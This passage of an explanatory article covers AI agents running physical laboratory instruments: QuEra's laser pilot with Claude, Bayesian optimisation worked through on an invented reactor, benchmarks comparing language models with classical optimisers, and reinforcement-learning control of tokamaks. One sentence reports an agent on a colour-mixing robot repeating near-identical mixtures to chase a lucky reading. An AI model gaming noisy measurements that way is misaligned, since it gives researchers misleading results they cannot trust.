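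In the final test, the engineers disturbed the laser 700 times, a hundred times in each of seven ways, without giving the script any information about the cause. The laser recovered 695 times, or 99.3%, which matches the figure in Anthropic's post. All five failures had the same cause, in the equipment, and the script reported none of them as a success. During the pilot, the laser also jumped to a wrong frequency 43 times by itself and recovered automatically each time.

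Noze and Digital Trends, in *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections*, both report that QuEra's earlier script had a 58% success rate. QuEra's post and the accompanying press release, QuEra (2026), give no rate for it. Recovery took 150 seconds with the old script and 5 to 10 minutes with a human expert, which is why accounts of the earlier recovery time differ. The new script takes 0.9 to 14 seconds, depending on the disturbance.

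*Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* notes that the old script took several months to write according to Anthropic's announcement, but two to three weeks according to QuEra's post. The difference affects what the trial demonstrates, because QuEra writes that the pilot with Claude also took weeks to set up. If QuEra's figure for the old script is right, the first AI-written script may have been no quicker to produce. It was much more reliable, though, and the later work went faster. The agent worked out settings for a second wavelength in one night.

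During recovery, an ordinary program that Claude wrote and tested runs without a language model. Its 99.3% success rate is good evidence that an agent can learn to write a controller by experimenting on real hardware. We can infer little from it about how well Claude would do if it had to handle each disturbance itself.

QuEra also had the agent adjust twelve interdependent settings of the control loop that holds the laser steady, and this time the model stayed involved. Before the tuning, the unattended laser lost its lock 1.6 times an hour. Afterwards it ran for about 19 hours without losing its lock, compared with about 30 losses expected at the old rate. The team then compared the agent's settings with a specialist's, using an instrument that had not been used for the tuning. The results were the same over most of the frequency range, but the agent's settings almost eliminated a source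 of noise near 220 kHz that the specialist's settings had left. According to noze, though, Claude could not diagnose faults in the physical hardware.

At Carnegie Mellon University, researchers connected a machine that dispenses liquids, a plate reader that measures samples, a robotic arm and several cameras. The equipment ran on three computers with incompatible software. The arm took its instructions from files left in a folder, and the plate reader had no programming interface, only buttons on a screen. Noze reports that writing the drivers and the software to coordinate the equipment took about eight hours, compared with several weeks for a typical installation by a vendor.

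The team then induced six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before anything moved. This is the right kind of test, but the researchers chose the faults themselves. The system could still have the weakness QuEra complained about in its old script, which handled only the failures its authors had thought of.

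Genentech, a biotechnology company, used MHS to automate a standard measurement of protein concentration. Claude found suitable speeds for drawing up the liquids, about 140 microlitres a second for water and 10 for a protein solution, and Genentech's experts confirmed that both were reasonable. Claude also recovered without help when the machine failed to pick up a pipette tip. When bubbles in the protein solution caused an error, Claude treated it as a software problem and retried in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. Researchers had to explain that the cause was physical and that Claude should move to a clean well and mix less. Claude did so for the rest of the run, and the team saved the lesson as a reusable instruction.

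The command path worked correctly, with the driver carrying out each command and returning a valid error. But the error contained no mention of bubbles, and retrying is a good response to many software faults. To do better, the agent needed information about how protein solutions behave as well as how the machine works.

### Recording procedures as well as devices

An MHS reference file mainly describes a device. Laboratory work also requires knowledge of procedures, such as which measurement to make first and what a bad result looks like. Shuxiang Cao, Zijian Zhang and colleagues, a team of Oxford researchers and their collaborators, built a framework called k-agents to record that kind of knowledge and introduced it in *Agents for self-driving laboratories applied to quantum computing* (2024).

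In k-agents, language-model agents hold separate pieces of laboratory knowledge, including which operations are available and how to analyse the results. An execution agent turns a written procedure into a state machine, a set of stages with rules for moving between them. In the reactor, one stage might be a run at 80 °C. If the yield is above 55%, the procedure moves on to testing the flow rate. If the reading is too noisy, it repeats the run, and if there is no product, it moves to a pump check. At each stage, the execution agent finds the right operation, has it carried out and uses the analysis to choose the next stage.

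The Oxford team tried this on a real superconducting quantum processor, a chip whose components need careful calibration before they can compute. The agents planned and ran experiments for hours, and produced and measured entangled quantum states at a level the team judged comparable to human scientists. Quantum chips suit the method unusually well because every operation is already an electronic command and a failed measurement doesn't use up a sample.

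OpenAI describes a similar approach with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A researcher named Yankelevich gave the model written "skills" that explained how to run and evaluate each measurement on an uncalibrated six-qubit chip. The model chose the settings, operated the hardware and analysed the data. People supplied the procedures in both cases, so these trials show that a language model can follow and adapt expert instructions on real equipment, which is easier than working out the procedure from scratch.

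The two kinds of record complement each other. An arm's weight belongs in the description of the arm, regardless of who uses it. The advice "If there are bubbles, move to a clean well" belongs with the procedure for protein solutions, because following it could waste samples if the fault were a loose cable.

### What the interface leaves out

A technician in the room can notice a sticking plunger, hear a pump start to grind, or smell solvent from a leaking joint. The agent can detect these problems only if someone has installed suitable sensors, such as a pressure sensor for the plunger, a microphone for the pump, and a gas detector for the solvent. A technician can also notice problems that nobody thought to install a sensor for.

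Tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people can't fully put into words, is harder to supply. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. He found that none had succeeded using written information alone, and that those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. An MHS agent that interviews a scientist has the same difficulty, because the scientist can answer only the questions the agent asks and may not know which habits matter.

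QuEra's trial offers a partial way around this. The company describes laser relocking as know-how passed from student to student for more than twenty years, yet Claude found a working method mostly by trying things on the laser. It could do this because the instruments recorded whether each attempt had worked, and a failed attempt took only seconds. Handling a delicate tissue sample also takes skill, but a failed attempt may destroy the sample, and the damage may not appear in any reading until much later.

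Some equipment has no programmable connection. Anthropic says that MHS doesn't yet work with such hardware and that the company is talking to manufacturers about building drivers in. Laboratories can sometimes find a workaround, as Carnegie Mellon did by having software operate the plate reader's screen. But a water bath that has only a dial needs a motor or a person to turn it.

Moving things between machines raises the same problem. Tetsuwan Scientific, a laboratory-automation company, used MHS in a test for water pollution, and a camera detected bubbles in a tube. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* compares two accounts of the response. According to Anthropic, the agent found a networked centrifuge that could spin the bubbles out and sent it commands. Tetsuwan adds that the system messaged a human operator, who carried the sample to the centrifuge and back.

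## Choosing the next trial when trials are few

The agent has to decide which experiments are worth running because physical trials are slow. AlphaZero learned chess by playing 44 million games against itself in about nine hours. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a commercial robot mixed food colouring, and each trial took about four and a half minutes. At that rate, 44 million trials would take roughly 380 years. Rainbow, a laboratory with several robots at North Carolina State University (NC State), can run up to 1,000 experiments a day, according to Nanowerk (2025). Even at that rate, 44 million would take about 120 years.

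Most trial budgets are much smaller. The colouring robot ran 48 trials per campaign, and a standard plate for biological tests holds 96 samples. That is too few results for a policy that learns by small corrections, like the bell-curve one in the first section. Chen and colleagues write that reinforcement learning from live trials alone is "rarely affordable in physical labs". Instead, laboratories mostly use Bayesian optimisation to choose recipes.

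### The surrogate

Bayesian optimisation repeats a short cycle. The software fits a surrogate model to all the results so far, uses it to predict the outcome of each untried experiment, and scores each one with a formula called an acquisition function. The laboratory runs the experiment with the highest score, and the software adds the result to the data and refits the surrogate.

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. It treats the yields at different temperatures as random quantities that vary together, more closely when the temperatures are closer. Before the first run, the software needs a typical yield μ, a standard deviation σ for how far yields stray from it, and a length scale ℓ for how quickly they change with temperature. For the invented reactor, suppose these are 50%, 10 points and 20 °C. A common formula for the correlation between the yields at temperatures x and x′ is

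ρ = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

After a single run with yield *y*, the predicted mean *m* and uncertainty *s* (a standard deviation) at another temperature are

m = μ + ρ(y − μ)

s = σ√(1 − ρ²)

The run at 80 °C gave 58%. At 90 °C the correlation with that run is 0.88, so the prediction is 57.1% with an uncertainty of 4.7. At 120 °C the correlation is only 0.14, and the prediction is 51.1% with an uncertainty of 9.9, almost the same as with no data.

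Several results require matrix algebra, but the reasoning is the same:

m(x) = μ + kᵀK⁻¹(y − μ)

s²(x) = σ² − kᵀK⁻¹k

Here **y** is the list of results, **K** holds the covariances (σ² times the correlation) between the temperatures already tried, and **k** holds the covariances between those temperatures and x. With all three reactor runs, the prediction is 58.9 ± 0.9 at 85 °C and 45.4 ± 7.2 at 120 °C. The parabola in the first section gives a similar prediction at 85 °C.

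These formulas assume exact readings. If the detector is noisy, the software adds the noise variance to the diagonal of **K**, so the fitted curve no longer has to pass through every point.

The uncertainty also depends on the length scale. If ℓ is 10 °C instead of 20 °C, the model uses the same three runs to predict 58.0 ± 4.2 at 85 °C, which is more than four times the uncertainty. Software usually estimates the length scale from the data, but it can't do this reliably with only a handful of runs.

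### Scoring the candidates

Suppose the run at 85 °C yields 60%, which becomes the best result so far, *f*. The agent can now also change the concentrations of the liquids, and the surrogate predicts the yields of three untried recipes, A, B and C.

A popular acquisition function is expected improvement (EI), the average amount by which a trial would beat *f*, counting any result below *f* as zero:

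EI = (m − f)Φ(z) + sφ(z), with z = (m − f)/s

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. Recipe A, a small change to the current best, has a mean of 62 and an uncertainty of 1. Its z is 2, so EI = 2 × 0.977 + 1 × 0.054 ≈ 2.01. Recipe B, which is less familiar, has a mean of 58 and an uncertainty of 8. Its z is −0.25, so EI = −2 × 0.401 + 8 × 0.387 ≈ 2.29.

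Recipe A will almost certainly improve on the current best by a little, while recipe B has only a 40% chance of improving on it at all, but the gain could be large. The agent therefore tries B first, although the surrogate predicts that B will do worse than the current best.

Other acquisition functions can rank the recipes differently. Probability of improvement ignores the size of the gain. An upper confidence bound adds a multiple of the uncertainty (here, double) to the mean. The last row of the table shows a measure of information, assuming detector noise of 2 points.

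| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted yield (%) | 62 | 58 | 30 |
| Uncertainty (points) | 1 | 8 | 12 |
| Probability of improvement | 98% | 40% | 0.6% |
| Upper confidence bound | 64 | 74 | 54 |
| Expected improvement (points) | 2.01 | 2.29 | 0.02 |
| Expected information about the recipe's yield (bits) | 0.16 | 2.04 | 2.60 |

A and B have similar expected improvement. If B's uncertainty were 7 instead of 8, its score would fall to 1.91 and the agent would try A first. A slightly wrong length scale can easily cause an error of that size.

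The trial's result then changes the scores. If B yields 66%, *f* rises to 66 and A's expected improvement drops almost to zero. If B yields 50%, the surrogate lowers its predictions for recipes similar to B, and the agent probably tries A next.

### When learning and improving call for different trials

To calculate expected information gain, the software needs a measure of uncertainty. For a belief *b* over a set of hypotheses, this is the entropy H(b) = −Σ b(ω) log₂ b(ω), and the gain from an action *a* is

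EIG(a) = H(b) − E[H(b′)]

where b′ is the belief after the result, and E is the average over the results that might occur.

An example is the repeated run at 100 °C in the first section, which tested whether heat damage or a pump fault was to blame. A 50–50 belief has an entropy of 1 bit. Either result would move the belief to 80–20, which has an entropy of 0.72 bits, so the run would reduce the uncertainty by 0.28 bits. Repeating it once more would reduce the uncertainty by only 0.18 bits on average. An agent that scored trials by expected improvement might never have repeated the run, because 100 °C had just yielded 52% and was unlikely to beat 58%.

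Measuring a recipe's yield gives an information gain of ½ log₂(1 + s²/σₙ²), where σₙ is the detector noise. By this measure C is the best trial in the table, although it will almost certainly not improve the yield. C is worth running if the laboratory wants to know where the reaction fails or to predict yields for other products, but not if it needs a good recipe soon.

Zeng and Luo (2026), in *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, measured this trade-off on recorded data from 36 protein experiments. Their program started with 96 measured variants of each protein, added 96 more in each of six rounds, and then predicted the quality of variants it had never measured. Choosing variants by upper confidence bound instead of at random raised its score for identifying the best unmeasured variants from 0.36 to 0.41. But it also lowered the correlation between the program's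 overall ranking and the true one from about 0.57 to 0.52, probably because the program measured promising variants and learned little about ordinary ones.

### Batches, costs and noise

A plate with 96 wells produces all its results at once. If the software filled it with the 96 highest-scoring recipes, most of them would be near-copies of B. To avoid this, the software picks B, updates the uncertainties as if B were done, picks the next recipe, and continues until the plate is full. It can do this because the formula for s² uses the settings of past trials but not their results, so the software can calculate how much a trial will reduce the uncertainty before anyone runs it. The plate saves a great deal of time, but the software has to choose the 96th recipe without the results of the other 95.

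Trials can also differ in how long they take. If A takes an hour and B takes three because the tube needs washing, the expected improvement per hour is 2.01 for A and 0.76 for B. Chen and colleagues describe a related strategy, in which cheap tests screen many candidates and expensive measurements confirm the few that pass.

Basic expected improvement assumes exact values of *f*. *LILO* (2025), which adds written feedback to Bayesian optimisation, uses expected improvement in tests where the feedback has no noise. With a noisy detector, the best reading so far may be partly luck, so the agent also has to decide when to repeat a trial. A later section covers this problem.

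Language models seem to handle this badly without help. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) had five models search 160,000 candidates in a simulation, with 60 measurements and 7.3% noise. On an artificial landscape, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used between 75% and 94% of their measurements on candidates they had already tried. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only 14% on repeats and often chose its winner from a single measurement. A simple script that re-tested its best candidate and tried one-letter changes to it used 24% on repeats and ended with a better candidate than any of the five models.

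The three models seem to have repeated measurements too often because they were short of ideas for what to try next. Giving them a list of untried candidates reduced the repeats, while a summary of past readings barely changed their behaviour. The right amount of repetition also varies with the problem. On two real protein datasets with the same noise, the best scripts used at most 1% of their measurements for repeats. The models in this test had no tools, so the results may not apply to an agent that can run statistical code.

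### PoLARIS and its 120 experiments

PoLARIS, another self-driving laboratory at NC State, used closed-loop selection to make a difficult material, double-perovskite nanoplatelets. These light-emitting crystals are billionths of a metre thick and contain up to six elements. According to NC State's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours*, people chose the starting materials and set the goal of the brightest possible emission without lead. The software varied the amounts of the ingredients, the temperature and the reaction time. The system made each recipe in a droplet flowing through a tube and analysed the droplet's optical properties before choosing further recipes. The results appeared in *Nature Communications* in May 2026.

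The number of settings and how sharply they interact are better guides to the difficulty of a search than the number of possible recipes. PoLARIS ran 120 experiments in 12 hours, and NC State puts the number of possible recipes in the billions. Testing even one billion at that rate would take more than 11,000 years, but a single trial can improve a surrogate's predictions for many similar recipes. For example, dividing the temperature range into steps of 0.1 °C instead of 1 °C creates ten times as many recipes, but neighbouring ones give nearly the same result.

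NC State reports that the campaign improved the brightness and found the "best-in-class" material of its type. But neither its announcement nor the paper's abstract gives the size of the improvement, or a baseline such as 120 recipes chosen at random. The campaign is good evidence that a machine can run this loop quickly on a real and complicated material, though it doesn't measure how much the choice of experiments contributed to the result. The team also used the reactor to infer how the ingredients react.

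### Comparing methods on the same task

Bayesian optimisation works best when each trial is a single choice, such as a recipe. Reinforcement learning is more useful when each trial is a sequence of choices and the result is known only at the end. With four possible reagents at each step, a ten-step synthesis has about a million possible sequences. *AlphaFlow* (Volk, Epps and colleagues, 2023) used reinforcement learning on a real droplet reactor that could add reagents, separate liquids and wash the product in varying order.

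*Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, addresses the shortage of trials by training a policy on old ones. It collected 1,389 CRISPR screens, experiments that alter many genes to find those that affect some property of a cell. It used 1,349 of the screens to train the policy, partly by reinforcement learning, and 20 others to test it. In each test, a method could choose ten batches of 100 genes and see the recorded results after each batch. The score is the number of relevant genes found, divided by the number expected from random choice.

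| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| BioBO, a form of Bayesian optimisation | 2.59 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.81 |
| Policy trained on past screens | 4.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol for three batches, then the trained policy | 5.67 |

The gap between BioBO and the others partly reflects how much information each had. BioBO started each screen without data from earlier ones, while the trained policy had learned from 1,349 screens and the language model had been trained on much of the biological literature. A simpler statistical method that also used the past screens scored 4.49. The table therefore mostly measures the value of prior knowledge and is weak evidence that Bayesian optimisation is a poor way to choose trials.

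It is less clear how much language models learn from results during a campaign. *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (Gupta, Hartford and Liu, 2025) tested this by shuffling the results, so that each gene received another gene's measurement. A model that used the feedback should have performed much worse. In one dataset, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found about 59 relevant genes with true results and 58 with shuffled ones, and the other datasets showed no consistent loss. Classical methods also beat the language models on most of the gene datasets, but that comparison used two small open models.

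Newer models do use the feedback somewhat. When Edwards and colleagues withheld the results, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell 7%, from 4.71 to 4.38, so most of its performance came from what it knew before the first batch. Zeng and Luo likewise found that a language model choosing the measurements had no detectable advantage over a fixed upper-confidence-bound rule. Taking the model's advice once, at the start, worked about as well as taking it in every round. In *SlowLab* (2026), a benchmark that simulates a year of crop experiments, three language models and a conventional baseline all failed to benefit from readings taken during the growing season.

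*Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* (MacKnight, Regio and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 language models with six versions of Bayesian optimisation on six sets of recorded chemical reactions. The best language models matched or beat Bayesian optimisation on the five sets with a single goal, and their advantage was clearest where good reaction conditions were rare. Bayesian optimisation did better on the sixth set, which had two goals and repeated measurements that sometimes disagreed.

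All six sets involved choices among categories, such as which solvent to use. A Gaussian process is at a disadvantage there because solvents, unlike temperatures, have no natural order. MacKnight and colleagues recommend Bayesian optimisation for continuous settings but didn't test any.

Qin and colleagues compared Bayesian optimisation with an agent based on Claude Opus 5 on a real robot, which mixed red, yellow and blue dye with water to match a target's light absorption at three wavelengths. Bayesian optimisation matched the first target at trial 21 and the second at trial 34, but did not match the third in 48 trials. The agent matched the three targets in 10, 23 and 11 trials. Its prompt called the variables only x and y and did not mention that the task was mixing colours.

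This is the opposite of what the 2025 advice would predict, but there was only one run per method and target. Bayesian optimisation also used its first 12 trials on random mixtures, whereas the agent tried an equal mixture and then each pure liquid, an efficient way to begin a mixing problem. The agent then wrote code to fit straight lines and curves that level off, both reasonable shapes for light absorption. The optimiser used mostly default settings, and it might have matched the agent if a chemist had built the same curves into its surrogate. Later in its campaigns, the agent also repeated near-identical mixtures to try to get a lucky reading. Two of the paper's authors co-founded the company that makes the robot.

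*Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) argues that language models should be tested against strong purpose-built methods, and few of these tests fully meet that standard. The evidence so far supports using a language model to start a search in a well-studied field, but not replacing the optimiser with one in general, especially since most of the tests replay old data, where the model can only choose among trials whose results are already recorded.

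### What prior knowledge adds, and when it misleads

Prior knowledge is most useful before the first result. In the gene screens, Gemini 3.1 Pro did well in the early batches and then levelled off, while the trained policy started lower and kept improving. The language models also stayed within a narrower range of biological processes in each screen, which helps if the first guess is right but otherwise wastes trials.

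Background knowledge has to concern the actual problem to be useful. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) combines a language model with a surrogate and tests the combination with and without a written description of the task. The description improved early results substantially when it contained real information, such as the names of the settings and details of the experiment. Weaker language models made poorer use of the surrogate on one difficult mathematical problem.

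Language models' knowledge of common reactions can mislead them on less-studied ones. The sixth reaction set in MacKnight and colleagues' test used a little-studied reaction, and several models did better when given the original paper. The models may also have given too much weight to a single high yield when repeated measurements disagreed. Some models suggested the same experiment several times despite an instruction not to. A simple check in the surrounding software could prevent this.

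Bayesian optimisation has a similar weakness, because people build prior knowledge into the surrogate. MacKnight and colleagues gave some of their optimisers detailed chemical properties of each ingredient instead of bare labels. This helped with one reaction and hurt with two others. The added detail made the surrogate treat some recipes as similar even though their yields differed.

A laboratory can limit the damage from faulty prior knowledge by relying on it only at the start. Edwards and colleagues switched from the language model to the trained policy after three batches. They found the best time to switch by testing different switch points on 20 past screens. A laboratory working on a new kind of reaction has no such records and would have to guess when to switch.

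## Learning from archives and simulators before using the instrument

An instrument that has run for years leaves a large record of what its operators did and what happened next, and engineers can often simulate the instrument too. An agent can train on either without wearing out the instrument, then start live trials with a policy that already works fairly well. The records come from the real instrument but cover only the actions its operators chose, while a simulator gives a result for any action but may be wrong.

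### Copying past decisions

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to reproduce recorded decisions. For the invented reactor, the data would be pairs, each with the readings before a run and the temperature the technician then chose. Training adjusts the policy π to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising

L = −Σ log π(aₜ | oₜ)

over all the pairs. The yields don't appear in this formula, so the policy picks up the technician's bad habits along with the good ones.

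Offline reinforcement learning uses the yields too. Each record contains the state, the action, the reward and the next state. Terranova, Voetberg and colleagues (2023) arranged telescope records this way in *Telescopes Drive Themselves*, though they compared their agent only with one that chose at random. Suppose one technician is good at warming up the reactor and another at keeping it steady afterwards. A cloned policy imitates a mixture of the two, but offline reinforcement learning can combine the first technician's warm-up with the second's steady running, because the rewards show which parts went well.

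A common method estimates Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action *a* in state *s*, and moves each estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where *r* is the recorded reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over all the actions *a′* available there. That maximum causes trouble. If the technician only used temperatures from 60 to 100 °C, the program still needs an estimate for 130 °C. Suppose it extrapolates to a yield of 65%, when in fact the liquid would turn to tar. The formula picks that estimate because it is the highest, and the error spreads to every state from which the agent could reach 130 °C.

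An agent running the instrument would try 130 °C once and find the tar. The archive has no run at 130 °C, so further training on it can't correct the estimate. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the estimated yield of actions that are rare in the records. With a penalty of 10 points, the estimate for 130 °C falls to 55%, and the agent chooses a familiar temperature that yields 58%. But a large penalty also rules out good ideas that nobody has tried, and the policy ends up mostly copying the technician's choices.

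### How small errors add up

Cloning has another problem, which gets worse as the task gets longer. Suppose a cloned policy makes *T* choices in a row and, in situations like those in the records, errs with average probability *e* per choice. Suppose also that each choice can cause at most one failed run.

Until its first error, the policy has done what the technician would have done, so it is still in familiar situations. After the error, the tube may be half full of tar. If the technician never let that happen, the records contain no example of what to do about it, and in the worst case every later run fails as well. A first error at step *t* then costs T − t + 1 runs. If eₜ is the probability of an error at step *t*, the expected loss is at most

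Σ eₜ (T − t + 1)

The probabilities eₜ add up to eT. If each is multiplied by the number of runs lost to an error at that step, the total is largest when all the probability falls on the first step, where an error loses all T runs. The total is then eT × T = eT².

With *e* = 0.001 and T = 150, this bound is 22.5 failed runs. If errors did not compound, each would cause one failed run, and the expected number of failed runs would be eT, or 0.15. Spreading the errors evenly over the 150 steps gives a bound of 11.3, which still grows with the square of T.

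Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved the quadratic bound in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. It is a worst case, and many instruments recover from a bad choice by themselves. *From Historical Schedules to On-Sky Control* (Hur, Drlica-Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder pattern that suggests compounding errors. On simulated nights, the data quality from a cloned scheduler for the Blanco telescope in Chile began level with the original program's and ended about 13% lower.

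The remedy is to get expert decisions for the situations that the learner reaches. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) presents one version, called DAgger. The cloned policy runs the task, and the expert writes down what they would have done in each situation that came up. The program adds these decisions to the old records, retrains the policy and repeats the process. In the reactor example, the technician would now see a half-clogged tube and write "flush before heating".

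The new bound is *uTe*, where *e* is now the error rate in the learner's own situations and *u* is the most runs that one error can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the technician can always repair the damage with the loss of only three runs, *u* is 3, and with *e* again at 0.001 the bound is 3 × 150 × 0.001 = 0.45 runs. If one error can destroy the reactor, *u* is 150 and the bound is 22.5 runs again. Ross and colleagues tested the method on two video games, where errors did no real damage. On an instrument, the method requires letting an imperfect policy make its errors, or at least share control with the expert.

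### Practising in a simulator

In a simulator, the agent can try actions that nobody has ever taken and fail any number of times. But training rewards whatever scores well in the simulation, including actions that score well only because the simulation is wrong. For example, if the simulated reactor omits the tar that forms in the real one at 130 °C, the policy will settle on that temperature.

One protection is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's parameters during training. At the start of each simulated campaign, the program might draw the heater's delay at random from 20 to 60 seconds and hide the value from the policy. A policy that depends on a delay of exactly 40 seconds does badly in most campaigns, so training favours one that copes with the whole range. Such a policy is usually not the best for any particular delay, and it has little protection if the real delay is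 90 seconds. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025), which describes controllers for a fusion experiment, treats the range of conditions varied in training as the limit of reliable use and reports less precise control outside it.

When there are no good equations for an instrument, a program can learn a world model from archived records. The model predicts the instrument's behavior one step at a time, and feeding each prediction back in produces a simulated run of any length. A surrogate model, by contrast, usually predicts only the final result of a trial. A world model is still limited to what the records cover. Researchers often train several models on different random samples of the records as a precaution. The models tend to disagree more where data are scarce, so their disagreement is a rough warning that the predictions are unreliable.

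### Plasma control in the TCV tokamak

The best-known case of a policy moving from a simulator to a large scientific instrument is in fusion research. A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped vacuum vessel in which magnetic coils hold a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from its atoms. Tall plasmas keep their heat better but are unstable. A small movement up or down grows exponentially unless the coils counteract it within a fraction of a millisecond.

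In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained policies for TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. Conventional designs use separate controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape, and engineers have to rework them for each new shape. Each policy was a single neural network that controlled all the coils.

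| Part of the loop | In TCV |
|---|---|
| Observation | Readings from 34 magnetic-flux loops and 38 field probes, and the currents in 19 coils |
| Action | A voltage for each of the 19 coils |
| Time step | 0.1 milliseconds (10,000 decisions a second) |
| Policy | A network with 266,280 weights that has to finish its calculation in 0.05 milliseconds |
| Reward | A score from 0 to 1 for how close the plasma is to its targets |

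The program scored each quantity, such as the plasma's current or the position of its edge, from 0 to 1 based on how far it was from its target. It then combined the scores into a reward, using a formula that favoured improving the worst one. Breaking an operating limit ended the simulated run with a large negative reward. The discount factor was 0.99 per step, so a reward 10 milliseconds in the future counted for 37% of its value.

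Training took one to three days, with 5,000 copies of the simulator running at once. The team drew the plasma's resistance, pressure and current distribution at random, within ranges taken from past TCV experiments, and also modelled sensor noise and delays. They knew the simulator was inaccurate in some regions, so they ended any simulated run that entered one, and the policy learned to avoid them.

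On the real machine, a conventional controller formed the plasma and then handed control to the policy, whose weights were fixed after training. In a test of basic control, the typical errors were 0.75 cm in shape and 0.62 kA in current, within the 2 cm and 5 kA that the team considered acceptable. Other policies produced several advanced shapes and held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds. These trials compared the policies with accuracy targets, not with a conventional controller doing the same task. A steady error remained in some quantities.

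Degrave and colleagues also considered using TCV's archive, but doubted that it was varied enough, and there is little or no data on plasma shapes that nobody has made. Their result shows that a policy trained in simulation can control a real and very fast instrument. It is weaker support for Silver and Sutton's proposal, because the policy used the real plasma's response to set the voltages but did not learn from it.

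### What later fusion work has added

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026) wanted to control how fast plasma rotates at each point from its centre to its edge in DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. They had no good simulator for this task, so they trained 25 world models on about 18,000 past experiments, each with roughly four seconds of data at 20-millisecond intervals. They then trained a control policy on runs simulated by these models. Each run used one model picked at random, so the policy had to work with all 25.

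The team then compared training methods inside the world models. Behaviour cloning had an average error of 36.5, lower than nine of the eleven offline reinforcement-learning methods. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that used the world models as a simulator, had the lowest error, 29.5. The team attributes the offline methods' higher errors to their penalties, which it says made the policies too cautious. But PPO was trained in the same models that produced the scores, which gave it an advantage over methods that learned only from the records.

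On the real tokamak, the PPO policy adjusted heating and gas in physically sensible ways when the target changed, but the rotation stayed consistently off target. At one point the rotation near the centre jumped, for reasons the team could not identify, and then moved back towards the target without help from the controller. A reward based on rotation would have credited the policy for that recovery.

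*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent trial with a narrower task. The team trained a policy to keep the plasma at the right height in a machine run by the Chinese energy company ENN. Of 251 earlier experiments there, 95 had ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma, mostly because of vertical movement. The policy controlled the height in more than ten real experiments. In seven that the team analysed, its average error was typically 1 to 5 mm, comparable to the existing PID controller's, and it used less voltage.

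The EXL-50U team also tried to correct steady errors, which had appeared in TCV and DIII-D too, by simply adding the integral term from PID control to the learned policy. In a simulation of an experiment not used for training, the policy without this term had a time-weighted error of 14.1, worse than the 6.7 of the PID controller it was meant to replace. Adding the term cut the policy's error to 3.1.

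Other groups want one policy that can produce many plasma shapes without retraining. *Plasma Shape Control via Zero-shot Generative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports simulation tests of such a policy for the HL-3 tokamak.

### Measuring the simulator gap

The simulator gap is the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and its performance on the instrument under the same conditions. Researchers measure it by recording the conditions of a live run and replaying them in the simulator. Hur and colleagues found no gap in average data quality when they replayed the conditions from their half-night on the telescope, but this test covered only one period of good weather.

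Sonker and colleagues replayed their DIII-D experiment in simulation, where the policy tracked its targets noticeably better than it had on the real machine. They give several reasons. The simulated policy received smooth rotation estimates, the kind that software can calculate only after an experiment, while the live policy received noisier ones in real time. The world models also left out equipment delays, and a decade of upgrades had changed the machine. The replay could not show how much each difference contributed, because all of them were present at once.

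Changing one thing at a time helps engineers find out why a simulator's predictions differ from real results. Suppose the reactor's simulator predicts an average yield of 60% for a policy and the real runs average 55%. The engineers replace the simulated heater's temperatures with those the real heater reached, and the prediction falls to 57%. The heater then accounts for 3 of the 5 points, and the other 2 must come from elsewhere, such as the pump or measurement noise.

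Engineers can do a similar check before the new policy is used on the instrument, by running the existing controller in the simulator and comparing the result with old records. When Xing and colleagues did this for one EXL-50U experiment, the simulated plasma swung widely or went out of control, although the real one had only oscillated. The simulation matched after they multiplied its position signal by 2.3 and added realistic noise. For another experiment, they needed a factor of 2.6. They chose each factor to fit its experiment, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

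Even a perfect match with the old controller would leave some doubt, because the new policy may take the instrument into states the old one never reached. It therefore makes sense to limit the new policy's authority at first. On EXL-50U, the policy had control only within fixed voltage limits and during a set window, which lasted 200 milliseconds in one experiment. The normal controller ran the machine outside that window. Degrave and colleagues also warn that their policies are not guaranteed to avoid disruptions, and that a tokamak that can't tolerate disruptions needs a fallback controller or an interlock.

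Another way to limit authority is to restrict how far the new policy can depart from the old one:

a = a_old + clip(a_new − a_old, −δ, δ)

Here "clip" cuts any difference larger than δ down to δ. With δ at 2 °C, if the old program would set 80 °C and the new policy would set 95 °C, the reactor runs at 82 °C. The engineers replay each batch of runs in the simulator and raise δ only while its predictions match the results. But they learn very little from runs at 82 °C about what would happen at 95 °C, so each increase in δ is still a small experiment.

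## Agents that point telescopes

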